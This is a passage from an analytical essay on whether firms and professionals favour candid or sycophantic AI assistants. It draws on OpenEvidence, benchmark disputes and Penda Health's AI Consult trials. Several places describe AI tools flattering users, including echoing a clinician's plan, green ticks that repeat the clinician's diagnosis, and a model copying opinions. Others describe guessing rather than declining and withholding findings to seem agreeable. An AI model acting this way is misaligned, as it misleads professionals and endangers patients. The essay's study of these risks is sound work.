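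Roughly a third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management and only 14% were about diagnosis, according to *OpenEvidence*. Physicians also often asked about fields other than their own. The share of such questions was 35% in some specialties and as high as 88% in emergency medicine, according to Nonalgorithmic. A cardiologist who looks up the dose of an unfamiliar antibiotic has no opinion for the tool to flatter, but is also poorly placed to notice a wrong answer.

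Physicians who had graduated within the past ten years used the platform most, at about two and a half times their share of the workforce. Junior professionals in other studies were more likely to follow wrong advice, so the heaviest users may most need an assistant that flags uncertain answers. The *JAMA* study shows that clinicians use the platform habitually, but it did not measure accuracy or the effect on patients.

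*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early studies, found that the platform avoided invented citations but often reinforced clinical decisions instead of changing them. Reinforcement was the correct response if the decisions were good, but the platform may also have picked up the clinician's plan from the question and looked for support. To tell which happened, researchers would need to run the kind of test described earlier, asking the same question with and without the clinician's opinion.

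A vendor that depends on doctors' goodwill can still sell them candour. In *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, Pennic (2026) reports that OpenEvidence introduced a feature in July 2026 that rates the quality of medical studies with GRADE, an established system for judging how far to trust evidence. A doctor who sees that a treatment rests on weak studies learns something inconvenient but useful. However, criticism of a study is easier for doctors to hear than criticism of their own diagnosis, because somebody else wrote the study.

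### From the doctor to the hospital

OpenEvidence already had partnerships with more than 500 health systems and provider groups when it opened its hospital version to every US hospital on December 3, 2026. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, reports that any of these hospitals can now connect the product to their electronic patient records for free. Hospitals pay no licence or integration fees, and they get an institutional agreement on patient data and support for the launch, according to Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*. At Cedars-Sinai, one of the company's partners, more than 60% of queries drew on the patient's record six months after launch.

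Hospitals without such a partnership gain some influence from the offer. Any hospital can set rules for how its doctors use the tool. MaineHealth, for example, told its doctors not to enter protected health information. A hospital that signs an agreement can also add its own treatment protocols, which the platform shows alongside national guidance. The tool could then point out where a physician's plan departs from the protocol. It also has access to the patient's record, so in principle it could mention a troponin result the physician had overlooked.

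But a hospital that pays nothing has no financial leverage over the vendor. It can disconnect the records or choose another product, though doctors who already relied on OpenEvidence would probably object. Professionals' reliance on a product helps the vendor win over their firm, much as employees' enthusiasm helped ChatGPT at Amgen.

OpenAI took the two routes in the opposite order. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* reports that the free product followed ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI launched for organisations in January. The free version includes clinical search with citations and lets clinicians earn credit towards their required continuing education, a benefit unrelated to the candour of its answers. OpenAI tells these clinicians to verify information independently as appropriate. If a clinician prefers the free version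 to the one the hospital pays for, that choice will show up in the hospital's usage report.

### What popularity shows

OpenEvidence presents its popularity as proof of quality. In a July 2026 press release, the company announced that physicians in a study by Stanford and Harvard researchers had chosen its product over all other AI chatbots combined (OpenEvidence, 2026). It called such choices the most demanding test of a clinical tool and claimed that physicians' daily use "cannot be bought, bundled, or engineered into a workflow". Less than five months later, it offered to build the product into every American hospital's record system at no charge.

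The argument has some merit, because doctors have years of training and would notice a tool that was often wrong about their own specialty. They are less likely to notice errors in the large share of questions that fall outside it.

An evaluation in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 gives more reason for doubt. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on all three tests. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini scored 97.4% on medical exam questions, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

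*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. General models may have seen the exam questions and their answers in training, and a panel of AI models graded the responses. After peer reviewers raised this problem, the researchers added 100 questions based on real physicians' queries. Twelve physicians judged the answers, three for each, without knowing which model had written them. The general models won again.

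Even that third test measures something close to preference. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, pointed out that general models are more fluent and conversational, which would help them in an overall ranking. The physicians did judge correctness and safety, but a smooth answer can seem more correct than it is. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, which Oermann denied. UpToDate objected to the small sample and the lack of a rigorous standard for the right answer. A later study found OpenEvidence ahead of the general models, but the company had helped collect the study's data and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

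The versions in the June evaluation are out of date. In September, OpenEvidence released three new models and announced a perfect score on the exam questions for another, Darwin (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Exam scores are not the best guide to hard cases. Boing Boing cites an NBC News report on an unpublished study in which OpenEvidence answered fewer than 45% of tougher medical questions correctly, despite a perfect score on the American medical licensing exam.

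If the general models were more accurate than OpenEvidence in early 2026, hundreds of thousands of clinicians were choosing the less accurate tool, but they may have had reasons other than flattery. OpenEvidence is free and cites its sources, and one paediatrician Spichak interviewed said it gives better answers, partly because its layout suits clinicians. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre, uses it for simple questions such as a drug dose, but turns to a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. A count of his questions would therefore include many more quick lookups than hard cases.

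The same caution applies to the law firms. Lawyers preferred Harvey and Legora for their interfaces, and some clients asked for Harvey because they had heard of it. None of these buyers compared candid and agreeable versions of a product with the same price, speed and design, so their choices are weak evidence of which they would prefer.

### When the firm does not want candour

The idea that firms favour candid AI assumes that the person who signs the contract acts in the interest of the whole firm. The innovation director in Asplund's interview described choosing a vendor as "almost like a dating process" in which the chemistry has to be right, because the vendor will help to sell the tool inside the firm. An executive watching a demonstration may be as pleased as any professional when the assistant praises the strategy it has just read. Someone whose success depends on high usage also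 has a reason to avoid a tool that irritates people.

The director's firm felt more pressure to use Harvey than Legora because clients asked for Harvey by name. The firm gives priority to products that clients request, though it still carries out its usual security review. Clients have good reason to want candour, since they suffer when legal advice is wrong, but these clients were asking for a brand they had seen in the news and in sponsorship deals.

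Some firms also bear little of the cost of errors. The court released Butler Snow without sanction, and many harmed patients never sue. In the earlier worked example, the firm bore 95% of the cost of each $20,000 error and gained $570,000 from the candid assistant. Suppose instead that it bore only 5%, that patients and staff bore the rest, and that the firm paid $250 in staff time for each contradiction. The candid assistant would save it $30,000 on 30 errors but cost it $33,000 for 132 contradictions, a net loss of $3,000. Such a firm would prefer the agreeable assistant for the same reason as the professional in that example.

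A firm may also dislike having an AI's dissent on record. Mock jurors were much more likely to side against a radiologist who missed a bleed if an AI had found it, and a hospital's lawyers could reasonably fear the same reaction to a log full of ignored warnings. A bank might have the same worry about an assistant that had questioned a deal before it failed. This is an inference from how jurors treated individual radiologists, not from firms' purchasing records. However, a firm that deliberately bought a less candid tool would have to explain that choice if it came out in court.

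Administrator settings can also make an assistant either more candid or more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann made a chatbot more sycophantic by adding one sentence, and a firm's administrator could do much the same, perhaps after complaints that the assistant was too negative.

### What buyers can measure

A firm that does want candour can compare products on many questions before anyone grows attached to one, which is an advantage over its staff. Some of this work is already public. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measures how often models guess by taking the questions a model fails to answer correctly and counting how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

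| Model | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The first figure comes from the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the others from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). At these rates, on 40 questions that neither model could answer correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 24 wrong answers and Gemini 4 Argon about two. For a hospital whose physicians often ask about specialties other than their own, that difference could matter more than a few points of accuracy.

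The rate needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that declined every question would never guess but would be useless. The rate also measures only part of candour, since a model that readily admits ignorance may still abandon a correct answer when a senior partner disagrees. Testing for that requires questions in which the user states a wrong opinion.

A good test result can become outdated when the vendor updates the model. A firm that tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Wednesday, April 23, 2025, would have had a noticeably different model by Friday because of an update. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update in advance and had given too little detail about the changes in its release notes.

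## What firms can do to get corrections heeded

A hospital that buys a candid assistant still has to get its physicians to act on the assistant's corrections. Penda Health, a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has worked on this problem since 2024, and several research teams have measured the results.

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised year of practice, and who treat people of all ages for almost any complaint. Penda gave them AI Consult, a tool that reads their notes and comments on them. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how one of them, Vyonne Njeri, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. The tool displayed a message to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound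 and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

### When the tool waits for a question

The first version of AI Consult used GPT-4 and gave its opinion only when a clinician pressed a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months in 2024. Clinicians rated about a third of its responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were favourable. But clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar, and ten of the staff interviewed used it only occasionally, often to confirm a decision.

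A clinician who is confident and wrong has no reason to consult an AI tool, so a tool that responds only on request misses some of the cases where the firm most needs it. Obong'o and colleagues recommend looking for alternatives to such tools. They also found that some clinicians had at first feared that the AI would replace them or doubted that it would add anything, and that training and support from colleagues eased these worries.

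Clinicians who did ask for advice usually left their notes unchanged after seeing it. This happened in 62% of the 1,469 records from the summer of 2024 that physicians reviewed for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026). Some of those notes may have needed no change, but Penda's own audit had found many cases where clinicians ignored correct, practical advice.

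The same review shows why a firm should not simply press its staff to accept more of the tool's advice. The advice led clinicians to remove a risk from their notes in 118 visits, but it was harmful in 115, and 67 of the harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. If all these risks were equally serious, the tool added more than half as many as it removed.

### A warning that appears on its own

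In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that uses GPT-4o and runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the tool checks everything written so far. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning marks a serious concern, which the clinician has to view and acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the decision or keep it.

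*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda adjusted this design. At first the tool checked the notes when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. Penda moved the check earlier, so that the clinician could correct a mistake before the patient heard about it. This fits the experiment in which people thought less of experts after seeing their mistakes, even though the experts had corrected those mistakes.

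Penda also cut the number of false alarms. In early tests, the tool gave red warnings too often for gaps in the patient's history. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but collecting them all would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda made the tool more lenient. It kept the red warning for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because a clinician cannot safely choose tests or reach a diagnosis without them. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that the tool also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

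During testing, a fault made the tool run a new check each time a clinician acknowledged a warning. This could produce a string of red warnings about notes the clinician was still writing. As Penda fixed such problems, the share of rated responses that clinicians marked as bad fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7%. In the earlier worked example, a similar cut in false alarms turned the professional's loss into a gain.

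The green tick was a late addition. Without it, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. But the tick is less reassuring than it seems, because reviewers later found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of the visits where the tool's last verdict on the diagnosis was green. The tool reads the clinician's diagnosis before judging it, so some of those ticks may only have repeated the clinician's opinion. In experiments by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o was one of the models most likely to copy a clinician's opinion.

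### Fewer errors on review

Penda randomly gave the new version to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Fifty-seven clinicians ended up with the tool and 49 without it. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the two groups they compare add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know the study involved an AI, reviewed the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

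The main results cover visits from March onwards, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors, 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in choosing tests. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 in every 100 visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49.

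The reviewers judged notes without meeting the patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end, and a general preference for fuller notes could make their care look better even if it was the same. Reviewers also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29 out of 1, about as low as the radiographers' score in the earlier X-ray study. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups. OpenAI, which sells the model behind the tool, funded the study, selected the reviewers and helped to analyse the results.

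### Coaching and personal scores

To see whether clinicians were acting on the warnings, Penda tracked its "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's final rating of any part of the record was still red. The tool also ran silently for the clinicians who could not see it, so Penda could calculate the same rate for them.

At the start, the rate was between 35% and 40% in both groups, so the warnings were making little difference. It later fell to 20% among clinicians who had the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

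In the meantime, Penda had appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to explain the tool, including its limits, and to coach colleagues. In training sessions, staff discussed real cases in which someone had acted on a red warning and improved a patient's care. Penda told each clinician their own rate and how it compared with their colleagues', which surprised many of them, and praised those who did well. Coaches also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Some had been writing them later, when the patient might already have collected the medicine.

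The improvement cannot all be credited to coaching. During the first month, warnings often arrived late or did not appear reliably, and Penda rewrote the software so that responses took less than three seconds on average. OpenAI also says that clinicians had often ignored red warnings because they did not know how important the warnings were. A short explanation might have fixed that without any scores. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards, but the margins of error overlap. No group of clinicians had the faster tool without the coaching, so it is hard to separate their effects.

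The clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the tool's first rating of some part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the ratings, and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Those who saw the ratings may have become better clinicians, or learned what to write in a note to avoid a red rating.

The improvement was uneven, and coaching may be least effective for the people a firm most needs to reach. The tenth of clinicians with the best records left up to 20% of their visits in red at the start and none by the end. Those with the worst records improved less and had slipped back by the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that they had lost interest in the tool.

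### What the clinicians thought of it

Of the 57 clinicians with the tool, 36 answered an anonymous survey. All of them said it had improved the care they gave, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. Respondents were either very satisfied (42%) or somewhat satisfied (58%).

The clinicians complained mostly about false alarms and delay. One got red warnings for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting up everything, including medicine. Another said the tool kept changing its approach to treatment. Others wanted fewer prompts, closer agreement with Kenyan guidelines or less documentation.

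These professionals liked a tool whose main job was to point out their mistakes, which suggests that professionals don't want only agreement. The result is encouraging because earlier studies found that people tend to give poor ratings to designs that reduce over-reliance. However, the 21 clinicians who did not reply may have been less keen, and nobody offered the group a more agreeable tool as an alternative. Clinical officers also often work without a specialist to consult. Njeri told Michigan Public that the tool was helpful about half the time and seldom wrong, and compared it to "having a superior". A hospital consultant with 20 years' experience might find that less appealing.

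The warnings made visits longer. The typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes for clinicians with the tool and 13.0 for those without. Penda therefore used about 48 minutes of clinicians' time for each treatment error it avoided, although the warnings also prevented other kinds of errors in that time. Even when its staff are willing, a firm may hesitate, partly because a clinic with a full waiting room has little time to spare.

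### The randomised trial

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026), tested whether patients fared any better. In a randomised trial at all 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, the researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, then telephoned patients three and 14 days after the visit.

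The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two physicians from a panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged each reported case without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool, and a third decided if they disagreed.

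| | 2025 study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with and without the tool | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,347 patients in the main analysis |
| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |
| Efforts to promote use | Coaching, personal scores and praise | No added incentives or enforcement |

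The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the others. This imbalance can distort the comparison if patients at some clinics are more likely to return unwell. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%. The margin of error runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not establish that the tool helped, though a small benefit remains possible.

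The notes did improve. The family physicians also rated 2,000 visits, and clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record. This supports the 2025 study's results, using a different panel and an analysis that did not involve OpenAI. However, OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

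Agweyu and colleagues also had experts examine 1,000 red warnings. The experts judged 92% of the warnings wholly or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Because complete refusals made up less than a quarter of cases, many of the faulted responses must have been partial, so a firm that counts only outright refusals would miss most of the problem.

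### Why fewer errors may not show up in two weeks

Most errors that a reviewer finds in a note do not make the patient return within two weeks. In the 2025 study, reviewers found treatment errors in about half the visits, while in the trial only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure. Someone with a cold will usually recover even if the clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic, and untreated high blood pressure may do no visible harm for years.

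The trial was too small to detect the benefit that the earlier study would predict. Suppose that treatment errors caused all 94 failures in the group without the tool, that the errors were equally dangerous, and that the tool prevented 13% of them. Failures would then fall to about 82, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

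Patients' behaviour is also an imperfect guide to whether a decision was right. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients who expect a prescription may be satisfied with an unnecessary one. A tool that stops clinicians from giving needless drugs could therefore improve care and still lead more patients to seek care elsewhere.

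Alternatively, the tool may have improved the notes more than the care. The trial found no detectable difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly for fever or diagnosed high blood pressure, and these measures depend less on how fully clinicians write up a visit. Some of these comparisons included few patients, so they do not settle the question.

The difference between the groups may also have been smaller than it would be in an ordinary clinic. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, at many of the same clinics, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool. The researchers add that Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback, which left less room for improvement.

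Even a clear reduction in errors may be hard to see in a firm's accounts. The AI tool cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower with it. But the saving goes to whoever pays for the antibiotics, who may be the patient or an insurer. A manager who looked only at returning patients would have found no clear reason to keep the tool or pay for coaching.

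### Withholding some advice

A firm can also try to make corrections more welcome by having the AI speak less often. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 455 who passed their checks. The participants, who were not credentialed professionals, made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. The experiment took about 15 minutes.

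Each decision had two good answers and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an answer, saw advice that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written, and could then change their choice. For one group, the AI advised on every decision. For the other, it withheld advice on two of the middle four decisions and displayed only "No advice available". The researchers had told this group that the AI would advise when it judged that its advice would help, but they chose the two decisions at random. This let them study how people react to a selective adviser without changing the quality of the advice.

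Everyone received sound advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to the recommended answer. They classed as experts the 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly.

| Participants | Accepted advice when the AI always advised | Accepted advice when the AI had sometimes withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| 115 self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
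| 340 others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Selective advice made the self-rated experts more receptive and seemed to make the others less receptive. The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant, but the others' decline on its own was not.

Among the experts, withholding advice mostly prevented a decline. When their first answers were poor, experts accepted corrections from the AI that always advised 57% of the time early on and 41% later. With the selective AI, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. These figures are rough because they rest on only 182 decisions.

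Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort. Experts who used the selective AI rated the burden of dealing with its advice at 2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for experts who always received advice, while the other participants reported no difference. But in the researchers' analysis, this lighter burden accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which experts' acceptance increased, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

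Withholding advice also has a direct drawback, because nobody can accept a correction they never see. If an AI gives self-rated experts 100 sound recommendations, they accept about 38. If it withholds a quarter of them at random, as the AI in the experiment did, they accept about 40 of the remaining 75. For the other participants, the number accepted falls from 73 to 51. Selective advice is therefore worthwhile for self-rated experts only if the AI mostly withholds the recommendations that matter least, and the case for it is even weaker for everyone else.

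A firm could give its confident staff an assistant that comments selectively and everyone else one that comments freely. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest sorting staff with a short questionnaire. But only people's opinion of themselves, not their accuracy on the tasks, predicted how they reacted. The questionnaire would therefore pick out the self-assured whether or not they are usually right, and a confident lawyer with poor judgment would receive less advice than a modest one with good judgment.

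An AI can also mislead by staying silent. It can candidly report "No advice available" when it has too little evidence, but if it finds a raised troponin and keeps quiet because the physician dislikes interruptions, it is withholding the finding to be agreeable. A hospital that wanted selective advice would have to set a level of danger above which the assistant always alerts the physician, much as Penda's tool does with red warnings.

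### What each measure asks of the professional

| Measure | What the professional has to do | What the evidence supports | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Nothing extra | Penda's clinicians rated fewer responses as bad after the changes | The tool may miss real errors |
| Selective advice | Decide some cases alone, without reading silence as approval | Self-rated experts accepted more of the advice they saw | Less confident people may accept less |
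| Coaching | Spend time discussing mistakes with a colleague | Unresolved red warnings fell by about half, alongside technical fixes | The least interested may not respond |
| Monitoring of overrides | Let the employer see each disagreement | Penda used it together with coaching, so its own effect is unknown | People may give in to wrong advice or avoid the tool |

Cutting false alarms is the easiest measure for professionals to accept, and it makes the others easier too. Colleagues will soon stop listening to a coach who urges them to heed a tool that keeps flagging sound prescriptions. A firm might also show how likely each piece of advice is to be right, which a professional can read at a glance. These ratings raised physicians' scores in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial described earlier.

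How much coaching and monitoring help depends on the quality of the advice. At Penda, experts judged about 92% of red warnings broadly sound, so encouraging clinicians to act on them was reasonable. In the Barrett's oesophagus study, the system was right in 77% of the cases where it contradicted a doctor, so the same encouragement would have led doctors to accept more wrong advice.

### When the tool becomes a supervisor

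A professional may accept private corrections but object if the employer tracks them. Once a manager can see every warning a physician has rejected, the assistant also becomes a way to supervise the physician. Those rejections could affect the physician's pay or promotion, or appear in a lawsuit. In the earlier formula, monitoring raises c, the professional's cost for each contradiction.

Some professionals might take their doubtful ideas to an assistant the firm has not approved. The firm would then lose both the warning and the information it had hoped to collect. This is conjecture, since neither Penda study reports whether clinicians turned to other tools. Penda's clinicians could also hardly avoid AI Consult, because it runs inside the patient record where they must write their notes. The objection is stronger for a law firm, where staff can usually work without opening the assistant.

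Other professionals might accept corrections too readily. A clinician with a personal score can improve it by correcting a real mistake, but also by making a needless change or rewording the note until the red warning disappears. In the 2025 study, reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of the visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis. They found none in the other 54%, so those clinicians may have been right to leave the warning unresolved. For tests, errors were about as common after a green verdict as after a red one. A firm that aimed for no unresolved warnings would be asking its staff to abandon some correct decisions.

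Suppose, with invented numbers, that two clinicians each receive 100 red warnings, of which 80 are correct and 20 are mistaken.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings left unresolved | 25 | 10 |
| Correct warnings rejected | 7 | 8 |
| Mistaken warnings followed | 2 | 18 |

Clinician B has a much better score, but A rejected fewer correct warnings and followed far fewer mistaken ones. If a firm ranked the two by unresolved warnings, A would learn to behave like B.

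Records of overrides are still useful because they help a firm tell whether staff rejected a warning or never saw it, and so whether to train the staff or repair the software. During the first month of the 2025 study, a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red warnings. Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen them, because the tool did not yet record acknowledgments and the warnings did not always appear.

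Overrides can also reveal faults in the tool. If several clinicians reject the same warning about injections for patients who cannot keep medicine down, the firm should probably change the warning. Reviewing overrides this way gives professionals fewer false alarms in return for being observed.

A hospital could learn which overrides were justified by having experts review sampled cases, as described earlier. But Penda's reviewers often disagreed, so a handful of cases would be a poor basis for judging one clinician. Results combined across many clinicians would be more reliable, and the hospital could use them to decide which warnings to keep and what to cover in training.
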